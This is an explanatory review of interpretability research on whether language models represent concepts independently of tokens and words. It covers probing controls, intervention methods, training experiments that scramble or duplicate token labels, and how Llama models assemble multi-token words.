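# Do language model concepts depend on tokens or words? The evidence and the tests for non-verbal representation

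## Tokens, words and concepts, and what it means to depend on a label

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes its prediction using vectors throughout. Researchers can read and alter these vectors while a model runs, so they can test whether the vectors stand for words or for something that different words can share.

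A concept, in the usual sense, is what "spider", the French "araignée" and the phrase "the animal that spins webs" have in common. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening unit of a university course on how language models work internally, takes the strong view that concepts are invariants, structures that stay the same when the wording changes with language or context. This works well as a definition, but as a claim about models it needs evidence, and that evidence is easy to misread because "depends on words" can mean several things.

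### One word on its way through a model

Tokens do not correspond exactly to words. A common noun such as "spider" may be a single token, but many words are split into several. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, "crookedly" ends in the tokens "ook" and "edly", neither of which means anything alone. Vocabulary size also varies between models. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) gives 32,000 tokens for T5, a Google model from 2019, and 128,256 for Meta's Llama 3.

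The model keeps a table with one learned vector per token, called the input embedding, and looks up the row for "spider". The row is the same whether the sentence is about a pet, a phobia or a card game. It then becomes the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream: a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. If *e* is the embedding and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the outputs of the layers, the vector at the end is simply

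*h* = *e* + *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ.

Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at "spider" can include information from earlier words. The other layers, called MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. A final matrix, the unembedding, multiplies *h* to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

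Elhage and colleagues also describe the limiting case of a model with no layers. The embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Its vectors depend only on the current token. One might think of these vectors as bare labels, and of concepts as forming only in the layers.

A vector can depend entirely on which token is present and still carry a fair amount of information about what the token means. Khatir and colleagues took the embedding tables of several models, which hold each token's vector before any context is added, linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched the resulting network for clusters. They found clusters of personal names, of numbers, and of places grouped by country. Among the tokens for years between 1816 and 2021, 96 per cent were within the three nearest neighbours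 of both the year before and the year after. Evidence that a vector is specific to a token is therefore not evidence that it holds no concept.

### Directions, probes, patches and dictionaries

Most of the methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a property along a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside a running model). Projecting an activation onto that direction gives a number for how strongly the property is present, and pushing the activation along it may change the model's behaviour. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) looks for the direction behind the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling ("a university", "an hour"). It also cautions that a property may occupy several dimensions instead of one.

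A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover a property from activations. To build one for spiders, the researcher collects activations from many sentences, labels each by whether the sentence involves a spider, and fits a set of weights that separates the two groups. The language model's own weights don't change.

Activation patching goes further by changing the model's activations. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and observes the output. If copying an activation from a sentence about spiders into a sentence about ants changes the predicted number of legs from six to eight, the activation carried information that the model uses.

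According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than its vectors have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate these features. An SAE is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Researchers name a direction by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label "spider" on an SAE direction is their description. A direction taken from the unembedding, by contrast, belongs to the token "spider" by construction.

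### Four questions that run together

With these tools, "does the concept depend on the word?" breaks up into at least four questions.

- Does the representation change with the input form? One can compare the activations for "spider", "araignée" and "the animal that spins webs". They will never match completely, since a model also has to keep track of the language it is reading. What matters is whether some part is common to all three and does the same work in each.
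- Does the model encode the concept along directions tied to output tokens? The unembedding gives every token a direction that raises its score. A representation might arise from any wording and still lie along the direction for "spider".
- Could the model have learned the concept without stable labels? This concerns the history of the model. Answering it takes training experiments in which someone alters the labels and sees what the model still learns.
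- Does the concept have a word at all? English has a noun for spiders. It has none for the hindmost leg on a spider's left side, although a phrase picks it out without trouble.

The answers can differ within a single example. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the middle layers under the Jacobian lens (J-lens). This readout scores each vocabulary token by an activation's average causal effect on the model producing that token now or later. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation along the "spider" direction with an equal amount along the "ant" direction and left the rest unchanged, the model answered 6.

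A description was enough to evoke the concept without the word "spider" in the input. On the output side, however, the concept was closely tied to the word, because the direction responsible for the effect is defined by the token "spider". The concept also has an ordinary English name that appeared throughout Claude's training text, so the experiment can't show whether Claude could have learned about spiders without one. Summarizing the result as "the model thinks in concepts, not words", or as the reverse, addresses only one of these questions. The activation may also contain other information about spiders that isn't tied to any token, which the J-lens would miss because it examines only directions that correspond to tokens.

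### Non-verbal, not verbalizable, pre-linguistic

Three terms for "without words" need the same care.

A non-verbal representation is information that a model holds and uses in a form not tied to a token or word. The term describes only the format, so a plain English sentence may still describe the content well.

Content is verbalizable if the model can report it in words when asked. In the same study, Claude was given a passage with lines of a fixed width and told to continue it. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some count of characters, but no number words appeared in the J-lens readout, and altering the number directions did not move the line break. When asked for the length of a line, the model gave a figure, and number words did appear in the readout. So the count was verbalizable even though its format was non-verbal while the model was wrapping lines. Calling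 content non-verbalizable is a stronger claim than calling its format non-verbal, because it means the model uses the information but cannot state it even when asked. A failed answer is weak evidence for that claim, since a badly worded question or a trained refusal can have the same result.

A pre-linguistic representation is acquired before, or without, learning from language. Psychologists use the term when describing infants who sort objects before they can speak. It refers to where a representation came from, which we can't determine by inspecting a finished model alone. A model trained only on text may well hold non-verbal information, such as the number of characters in a line, but it learned to track that number from text.

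### What a successful probe leaves open

Much of the evidence about concepts in models comes from probes, and a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. We can't tell whether that score is high or low without something to compare it with.

One worry is that the probe memorizes. Activations usually still carry the identity of the token, so a flexible enough probe can learn a list (this word is a noun, that one a verb) and score well with no help from anything the model worked out. For the present subject this is the central danger, since a probe that looks as if it reads a concept may be reading the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check. They gave every word type in the vocabulary a random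 label, the same label wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Only memorizing can solve such a control task. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Their test case was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, on ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have learned almost any labelling. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read off the first.

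A property may be present even when selectivity is low. In that case, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, one cannot tell what the probe has exploited. Belinkov points out that assigning random labels to words suits properties of words better than properties of sentences. Later researchers have adapted the idea to the shortcuts that probes could exploit in their own experiments. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written-out chain of reasoning will correct a direct answer when patched in. These probes could exploit position, because earlier activations succeed more often, so one control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama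 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure of ranking accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

For concepts and words, a more direct precaution is to train the probe on some expressions and test it on others. If a probe trained only on "spider" succeeds on "the animal that spins webs", it has not just memorized a list of words. Success on a synonym or a translation is weaker evidence because related tokens may already be close together in the embedding table, so the embeddings alone should serve as a baseline for those tests.

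An untrained-model baseline tests whether the information a probe finds comes from training. The researcher replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, keeps the architecture and fits the same probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) did this for BERT, a Google model from 2018, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative from the average of the activations over each text. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer was their advantage over probes fitted to 100 copies of BERT with random weights statistically significant.

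This can happen because a random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Sentiment is also easy to detect from individual words, and BERT is small and old, so the result is only weak evidence about what current models represent. It does show how much a probe can achieve without any learned representation. On parts of speech, the middle layers did outperform the random copies, but by much less than they outperformed guessing.

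A probe that passes all these checks shows that the information is encoded, meaning recoverable from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and the probe's success puts no constraint on what the model does next. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied, so the networks could hardly have used it to make these judgements. A probe still recovered tense from one of them with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing and 82.9 for the same network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from ready-made word vectors. When a network of the same type started from random word vectors instead, accuracy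 was 61.4 per cent.

Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that finds the directions from which a probe can read a property, deletes them from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. In BERT, how well a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much removing it hurt the model's predictions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clearer example in small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, a distance within the structure, and the bracket to be closed next (the "top of the stack"). Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, but blocking the model's attention to the top of the stack ruined its performance. These are different kinds of intervention,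 so their effects are only roughly comparable, but the near-zero effect for depth and distance doesn't depend on the comparison.

The size of a signal also doesn't show how much a model uses it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes speech models in which a probe can recover phonetic detail that accounts for a negligible share of the activations' variance. In the Claude study, a few token-tied directions never accounted for more than a tenth of an activation's variance, yet swapping two of them was enough to change the model's answer from eight legs, for a spider, to six, for an ant.

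Interventions can also mislead. A deletion may change nothing because another pathway in the network compensates, even though the model was using the deleted information. A patch can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway, which shows that the model can use the information that way, not that it normally does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists published examples of both. The spider swap is less likely to mislead than most interventions because it changed the answer to a specific number that the researchers could predict.

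## Training experiments that scramble, duplicate or replace token labels

Researchers test whether a model needs stable labels to learn by changing the labels before training a new model. In an ordinary model, the embedding table's row for "spider" can store what the model learns about spiders. The experiments below remove that row, split it in two, or fill it with meaningless numbers.

### A new random vector for every token in every passage

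Huang, Zelikman and colleagues ran the most drastic version in *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023). For each training passage, they drew a new random vector for every token in the vocabulary, so "e" has the same vector throughout one passage but an unrelated one in the next. To predict the next token, the network produces a vector, which is compared with each token's vector for that passage to give the scores. Because the input and output both use these random vectors, no weight in the network is specific to "e" or any other token.

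Averaged over the random draws, such a model is indifferent to relabelling. For every permutation π of the vocabulary,

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(π(*x*₁), …, π(*x*ₙ)).

It has to give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", which is the same phrase with its letters consistently swapped.

A model can still predict text because its weights can store how symbols recur. Suppose a toy language has only two texts, "ababab" and "babbbb", which are equally common, and the two letters are as likely to have been swapped as not. After "aba", the text is either "ababab" with no swap or "babbbb" with the letters swapped, which reads "abaaaa". The next letter is therefore "b" or "a", each with probability one half. If it is "b", the letters weren't swapped and the rest of the text is certain.

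On real text the ideal model of this kind does the same over all permutations at once:

*p*′(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁…*x*ₙ) = Σ_π *p*(π⁻¹(*x*ₙ₊₁) | π⁻¹(*x*₁)…π⁻¹(*x*ₙ)) · *P*(π | *x*₁…*x*ₙ).

The term in *p* is ordinary prediction under one guess about which symbol stands for which token, and *P* is the probability of that guess given the text so far. Huang and colleagues prove that the predictions of *p*′ come within an average distance ε of the true ones, with probability above 1 − δ, once the context length *T* satisfies

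*T* ≥ (*d*/ε⁴) · polylog(*d*, 1/ε, 1/δ),

where *d* is the size of the vocabulary and "polylog" stands for a factor that grows only slowly. The theorem covers any language whatever, but it describes a model that already has the true distribution *p* and lacks only the key. Whether a trained network gets there is an empirical matter.

Huang and colleagues trained networks with 150 million parameters, alongside standard models of the same size, for 250,000 steps on passages of 512 tokens, mainly from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With single characters as tokens, the gap between the two models started at about nine times the standard model's perplexity. After 511 characters, it had narrowed to 3.38 against 2.00 for the standard model. They call these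 results comparable, but that overstates the similarity, since the figures equal roughly 1.76 and 1 bits per character. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly. The bound suggests this would happen, because it grows almost in proportion to *d*, and most of those tokens never appear in a 512-token passage.

A probe showed that the character model was in effect breaking a cipher. Huang and colleagues froze the model, fed it English in a random letter code, and trained a small network to identify the real letter behind each symbol from the final layer's activations. By the end of the passage, the recovered key was on average 99.6 per cent correct. The probe is unlikely to have memorized a list of tokens, a common worry with probes, because a symbol's vector in one passage gives no information about which letter it stands for in the next. One passage replaced every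 "b" with "z" and described Joe losing his "zat" to the wind. The probe's guesses for "z" narrowed to b, h, c and m, since bat, hat, cat and mat all fit, and settled on b near the end.

Letters are not concepts, though, and the evidence at the level of words is only suggestive. It comes from a single hand-built prompt for the 32,000-token model. After a short story set in a café, the model had to pick the drink from "restaurants", "music", "coffee" and "father". It chose "coffee", which had occurred only once before.

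Lexinvariant models do worse than ordinary models mainly when the context is short or the task requires factual knowledge. An ordinary model can complete "The capital of France is", but a lexinvariant model sees only five unknown symbols. It may have learned in training that countries have capitals, but it can't connect that to France until it can work out from the passage which symbol means France. Huang and colleagues accept that practical use would need extremely long contexts that introduce every word and fact required.

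### Two labels for each token

A less drastic experiment keeps the labels fixed but gives every token two of them. *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) doubled a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens to 32,000 this way. Each time a token appeared in the training text, the model saw one of its two copies, chosen at random with equal probability. The copies started from different random vectors, and nothing marked them as a pair.

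The model was a small GPT-2-type model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. It reached a perplexity of 22.7, against 21.9 for the same model with a single vocabulary. This measure adds the probabilities of both copies, so the model isn't penalized for failing to predict which copy was randomly chosen. Without any sharing between copies, each would have had only half the data, and a single-vocabulary model trained on half the data scored 25.3. So the model shared most of what it learned between the copies, but it needed about 17 per cent more data to match the single-vocabulary model's performance. A model more than three times larger needed about the same percentage of extra data.

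The pooling came about through the input vectors, which were similar for the two copies of a token. Their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and unrelated vectors score around 0. Copies of frequent tokens had more similar vectors than copies of rare ones. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with only one copy of each token, the model scored 0.71 whether the test text used that copy or the other.

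This suggests a way to test whether two labels mean the same to a model: merge them, which should help if they are interchangeable. Near-duplicates such as "now" and "Now" make up 35 to 46 per cent of the vocabularies of several large models from 2023 and 2024, on a count that ignores spaces, capitals and plural endings. Merging all of them made the model worse, raising perplexity from 20.99 to 22.08, and the similarity of their vectors averaged only about 0.4. A capital letter often marks the start of a sentence or a name, and the model uses that information.

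### Copies that never meet

Because coin flips choose between the copies, both copies of "spider" appear next to both copies of "web", and training pushes the two "spider" vectors in the same direction. French and English don't mix like this, so writing each text entirely in one vocabulary or the other imitates two languages more closely.

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) shifted the character codes of English Wikipedia to create "Fake-English", which shared no token with any real language. They trained bilingual versions of BERT, tuned each on one language to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the other language. A model tuned on Fake-English scored 78.0 per cent on Fake-English and 77.5 per cent on real English. Replacing English with Fake-English lowered the score on Spanish only from 72.3 to 70.9 per cent.

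The transfer depended on the arrangement of words. Heavily shuffling the word order during the initial training cut the Spanish score from 70.9 to 62.5 and the Hindi score from 59.6 to 43.1. When only the frequency of each word was preserved, both scores fell to about 36, close to the 33 expected from guessing.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result from a similar experiment on GPT-type models. The experiment used the same model size and amount of text as the coin-flip experiment, so their results can be compared.

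| How the training text was labelled | Perplexity | Similarity of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary, all the data | 21.9 | n/a |
| One vocabulary, half the data | 25.3 | n/a |
| Two copies, chosen token by token | 22.7 | about 0.8 |
| Two copies, chosen text by text, 50/50 | 26.1 | 0.02 |
| Two copies, chosen text by text, 90/10 | 22.5 (common copy), 32.8 (rare copy) | 0.28 |
| One vocabulary, a tenth of the data | 48.4 | n/a |

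When the data was split evenly between two clones, the model did slightly worse on each than if it had trained on that clone's data alone. The vectors for matching tokens were unrelated, and what the model learned from fine-tuning on one clone transferred poorly to the other. With an uneven split, the model performed on the rarer clone as though it had seen about twice as much of that clone's data, and the vectors began to align. With ten clones in equal shares, the model also did better on each than it would have with that clone alone, perhaps because a small network lacks the capacity for ten separate copies of English. When the team repeated the uneven split with real English and French, performance on the rarer language improved a little, but they found no evidence that the split made the internal representations more alike.

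It is unclear why BERT transferred so well and the GPT-type models so badly. The models differ in architecture, training objective, data and length of training, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

Scaling up doesn't seem to remove the penalty for duplicating the vocabulary. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained models from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters on 131 billion tokens, with up to eight copies of the vocabulary. The penalty rose with the number of copies at every model size. At one checkpoint, a 42-million-parameter model with eight copies needed five times as many training steps as the same model with one. The penalty vanished when each token's copies began training with identical vectors and were then free to drift apart. So a solution shared across copies exists, but training from an ordinary random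 start doesn't find it.

Showing models which tokens match had surprisingly little effect. Howe and Wingate added training passages that appeared twice, once in each of two vocabularies. The models learned to translate between the vocabularies almost perfectly, but with two copies of the vocabulary, their ordinary predictions did not improve. The paired passages helped only when there were many copies, and a billion-parameter model with eight copies benefited only once the pairs made up half of the training data. A model can evidently learn which tokens correspond and still store what it learns separately for each vocabulary.

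### Similar structure, separate facts

Part of the explanation may be that structure doesn't always determine which symbols match. If every number on a seven-hour clock is replaced with three times itself, all the additions stay true. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 6 = 2. Someone who saw only sums in two notations could therefore learn both perfectly and have no way to tell which numbers correspond. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports this kind of result for models trained on addition in two artificial languages. The answers in the two languages occupied nearly the same subspace (an overlap of 0.944, against 0.211 for random subspaces), and interventions showed that the models relied on it for both languages, but the same number had different directions within it in each language.

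English is far less symmetrical than addition, so the pairing ought to be recoverable from text. Even so, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that facts stayed where the model had learned them. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on two clones of English and planted invented facts in the text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared a controlled number of times in each clone, and multiple-choice questions then tested recall. The score is the ratio

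100 × (accuracy gained per exposure in the other clone) ÷ (accuracy gained per exposure in the same clone),

so 100 means that it makes no difference where the model read the fact, and 0 means that reading it in the other clone is useless. The smaller model scored −2.6 and the larger −1.5, both of which amount to zero. A linear transformation could largely map one clone's embedding table onto the other's, yet matching tokens had no correspondence as the tables stood. The model had learned English twice.

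Tying part of each pair of vectors together made the facts transfer. The score was 8.6 with 20 per cent of the numbers shared and 82.7 with 50 per cent. When the paired vectors only started out identical, the score was 78.6, although Howe and Wingate's result might have suggested full recovery. But facts are a stricter test than general prediction, and training moved the matching vectors apart here.

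Real languages behaved much like the clones. English and Arabic scored 0.9 in the smaller model and 5.9 in the larger. Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent, keeping Arabic grammar and word order, and the smaller model's score rose to 12.6. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that the languages shared tokens but not their meanings, the score fell to 3.0. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) likewise found that how a shared vocabulary affects a bilingual model's representations depends on whether the shared tokens have similar meanings in both languages.

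This result is the hardest in the group to reconcile with the view that concepts are independent of words. If these models had formed a concept of Cultramive apart from its label, a second label used in the same way should have led to it. However, the models are small by current standards, and the experimenters made sure that no document appeared in both English and Arabic, whereas the web contains many translations. The facts were also about made-up names, where a model has little besides the label to go on.

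### Input vectors with nothing in them

All the fixed-vocabulary models described so far could adjust their input vectors during training. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025), Bochkov derived the input vectors from images of the written characters and froze them, so each token kept a stable identity but its vector held only its shape and nothing about its use. The models still learned language, and he concluded that meaning arises in the layers and isn't a property of the embedding table.

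His later experiments drop even the shapes. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, numbered 49,152 tokens and wrote each number in binary, which takes 16 digits. Digit *j* of token *t* is

*c*(*t*)ⱼ = ⌊*t*/2ʲ⌋ mod 2,

so token 5 becomes 1, 0, 1 followed by thirteen zeros. Repeating the 16 digits 128 times fills the model's 2,048 dimensions. Token 7 differs from token 5 in a single digit, whatever the two happen to mean.

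He trained four such models of about 1.7 billion parameters, and one with an ordinary embedding table, on 100 billion tokens of educational web text each. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the ordinary model scored 47.7 per cent and the others scored 42.3 to 44.5. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, the ordinary model scored 72.7 per cent and the others 70.5 to 71.5. Tokenizers tend to number common pieces first, so the digits may have carried some information about frequency, but a variant that scrambled them did about as well. Each large model was trained only once. In a smaller study with three runs per design, binary codes did slightly better than a learned table.

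A learned input table therefore helps, but a model can do without one. The models still had labels, because "spider" has the same code in every text and the first layers can learn to turn that code into any useful vector. The models also keep a learned output row for every token, about 100 million parameters in all. The experiment changes where the model learns about a word. Bochkov's general conclusion about meaning is also too strong for ordinary models, since Khatir and colleagues found that these models' embedding tables group years and countries sensibly. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), which introduced the binary codes, explicitly distinguishes its results from the stronger semantic readings of frozen embeddings.

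### Bytes, random splits and whole sentences

Another way to weaken the label is to change the unit. Byte-level models such as the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net have no fixed tokenizer and read text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. A single byte means almost nothing, so the network has to build "spider" from several bytes. But the word is always spelled the same way, so its spelling is as stable a label as a token number. A shared alphabet of bytes also doesn't bring "spider" any closer to "araignée". Gaber and colleagues note that no one has yet tested whether facts cross between scripts more easily in such models. There is some reason to doubt it, because K and colleagues found earlier that bilingual BERT transferred significantly worse with single characters as its units than with pieces of words.

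Researchers can also vary how words are split at random during training, so that "spider" is sometimes one token and sometimes several. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) trained a very small model this way. Its perplexity on heavily re-split text was 30.3, against 474.7 for a model trained on standard splits, but it did worse on text with standard splits, 53.1 against 29.8. The network can learn to treat several token sequences as one word, though this uses some of its capacity.

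Other designs predict units larger than a token. ConceptLM, from *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026), adds a module that predicts one learned code, called a concept, for each group of tokens. Its advantage over a comparison model grew as training passages lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Large Concept Models, the subject of *The Future of AI* (2025), predict in a space of sentence vectors. The word "concept" in these names isn't evidence that the models represent ideas independently of wording. A code is a concept only if different wordings of the same idea receive the same code, and better predictions don't show that they do. Sentence vectors come from an encoder, and if the encoder learned from tokenized text, token labels influenced the vectors through that training.

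### What a model can learn and what an ordinary one does

The lexinvariant models are the clearest evidence that a network can learn without fixed token labels. Such a network can learn a good deal about how language is structured, and it can apply that knowledge to new symbols when the context is long enough. These results don't show how an ordinary model stores what it knows, because an ordinary model has fixed labels from the start and using them helps it predict text.

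There is direct evidence that lexinvariant and standard training lead to different behaviour. Huang and colleagues gave both kinds of model short lookup tables of arbitrary symbols (A goes with 2, C with 4) and asked for an entry. With characters as tokens and the Pile as training text, the lexinvariant model was right 91.8 per cent of the time and the standard model 48.5 per cent. When the symbols appeared about as often as they do in real text, the standard model's accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent, and among models trained on Wikipedia it was higher than the lexinvariant model's, at 75.6 per cent against 63.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that the standard model was guessing common letters, which requires having learned something about each letter in advance.

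## How models assemble words and names from tokens

Many words and names have no token of their own, and so no row in the embedding table. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 Meta model, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, and "astern" means behind a ship. Capitalization can also change the split. "Hawaii" takes two tokens, while "hawaii" takes four. The model still uses such words correctly, so it must combine the pieces somewhere in its layers. If the result no longer depends on the pieces, the model has at least one kind of representation that is separate from tokens.

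### From four tokens to one vector

Llama-2-7b processes text from left to right, so its vector at "n", the first token of "northeastern", contains no information from the next token, "ort". Only the vector at the last token, "astern", can draw on the whole word. Names work the same way. "Star" could be followed by "Trek", so the model can't identify the film Star Wars until it reaches "Wars".

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) and *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens at this last position as the vector passes through the model's 32 layers. Their timings are averages over thousands of words and names, so the steps below are what we would expect for "northeastern", not measurements of that word.

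1. Before the first layer, the vector at "astern" is the embedding of the nautical word.
2. In layers 1 and 2, attention brings in the earlier pieces. The last token of a two-token word attends to the first piece more than a one-token word attends to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17 it attends less.
3. From about layer 3 or 4, the MLP layers add vectors that resemble the whole word.
4. In layers 5 to 7, the whole word is easiest to read out of the vector. By layer 9, probes do much worse at recovering the separate pieces.
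5. In later layers the word gradually becomes harder to read out, possibly because the vector is turning into a prediction of the next token.

To test the MLP step, Kaplan and colleagues took one-token words such as "eating" and split them into two tokens, "eat" and "ing". They then deleted the MLP outputs at "ing" whose closest match in the embedding table was "eating". The deletions affected only about 5 per cent of the layers, but the share of words the researchers could read out fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect. The method partly guarantees this result, because removing outputs that resemble "eating" makes the vector resemble "eating" less.

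A second test avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers. With country names split in two, the model gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time. Random deletions lowered this to 74 per cent, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent. So the model was using the assembled name to find the capital.

### What disappears at the last token

Feucht and colleagues studied how long individual tokens remain readable as a model processes them. For each layer, they trained linear probes on the vector at one position to recover the token there, each of the three tokens before it, and the one after. They then tested the probes on thousands of short factual prompts about named subjects, keeping only those that the model completed correctly.

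At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy in recovering both that token and the preceding ones fell sharply in the early layers. For example, a probe soon could not recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Accuracy did not fall this way at other positions, including "Star". The sharp drop also occurred at the last tokens of ordinary multi-token words in Wikipedia, and for both names and words in Llama-3-8b, whose vocabulary is four times larger. When a name was a single token, however, probes could still recover the token before it almost every time, so the loss seems to happen only when there are several tokens to merge.

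The probes' failures on the last tokens of names probably didn't come from seeing too few names in training. That would have made them fail on the first and middle tokens of names too, and they didn't. Names and other sequences from the test prompts were also about equally rare in the probes' training text.

If this erasure marks the places where a model forms a unit, it could be used to list the model's units. For a sequence of *n* tokens at positions *p* to *q*, Feucht and colleagues define the score

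ψ = [δ(*q*, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ *s*(*t*, *i*) · δ(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*),

where *t* runs from *p* to *q* and *i* is −2 or −1. The quantity δ(*t*, *i*) is the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe reading position *t* gives to the correct token *i* places away. The sign *s* is +1 if that token lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. The first term rewards a last token that stops being readable from its own position. The minus sign keeps fragments from scoring well: in "Cal", "g", "ary", the sequence "g", "ary" loses points if "Cal" fades at "g", because "Cal" is part of the same word.

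Feucht and colleagues cut 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring pieces and kept every multi-token sequence that appeared more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this gave about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9 per cent were whole words or names, such as "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". The method found only 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5 per cent of some 900 sequences were words or names. Many of the others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", and Feucht and colleagues suggest that longer units are more useful to a model with more whole-word tokens. That may be right, but the method also picked out a row of 72 equals signs and "enn State", and there is no authoritative list of a model's units to check the results against. The evidence for the erasure is much stronger than the evidence for the vocabulary derived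 from it.

### Getting the word back

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the last token's vector represents the whole word once information about the separate tokens is lost. They put this vector in place of the word in a new prompt, as if it were an entry in the embedding table, and asked the model to repeat the word twice. With vectors from the best layers, Llama-2-7b wrote out the complete multi-token word 64 per cent of the time. A vector from at least one layer worked for 77.4 per cent of the words. The model may not store the remaining 22.6 per cent as single units, or the prompt may have failed to retrieve them.

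The model can write the whole word from that one vector, so the vector still determines which tokens the word contains. But a linear probe can no longer read each token from it separately. "Erasure" is therefore a slightly misleading name, and "recoding" describes the change better.

The recoding also depends on whether the pieces make a word. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling their tokens, keeping prefixes at the front and suffixes at the end. A simple classifier that compared each vector with its nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with 89 per cent accuracy at the last token in layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61 per cent. They conclude that the signal comes from a completed word and not from tokens that often occur together. The comparison doesn't fully rule out the second explanation, since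 the last token also completes a longer familiar sequence than the one before it. The classifier's mistakes were understandable, such as rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting the nonword "nonwith".

Models can still form a representation of a whole word when it is artificially split or misspelled. When the researchers cut one-token words at random places, as in "ca" and "ts", the original word's embedding was the closest match to the vector at the last piece in more than 80 per cent of cases at the best layer. For typing errors, such as "develpoment", the figure was about 40 per cent.

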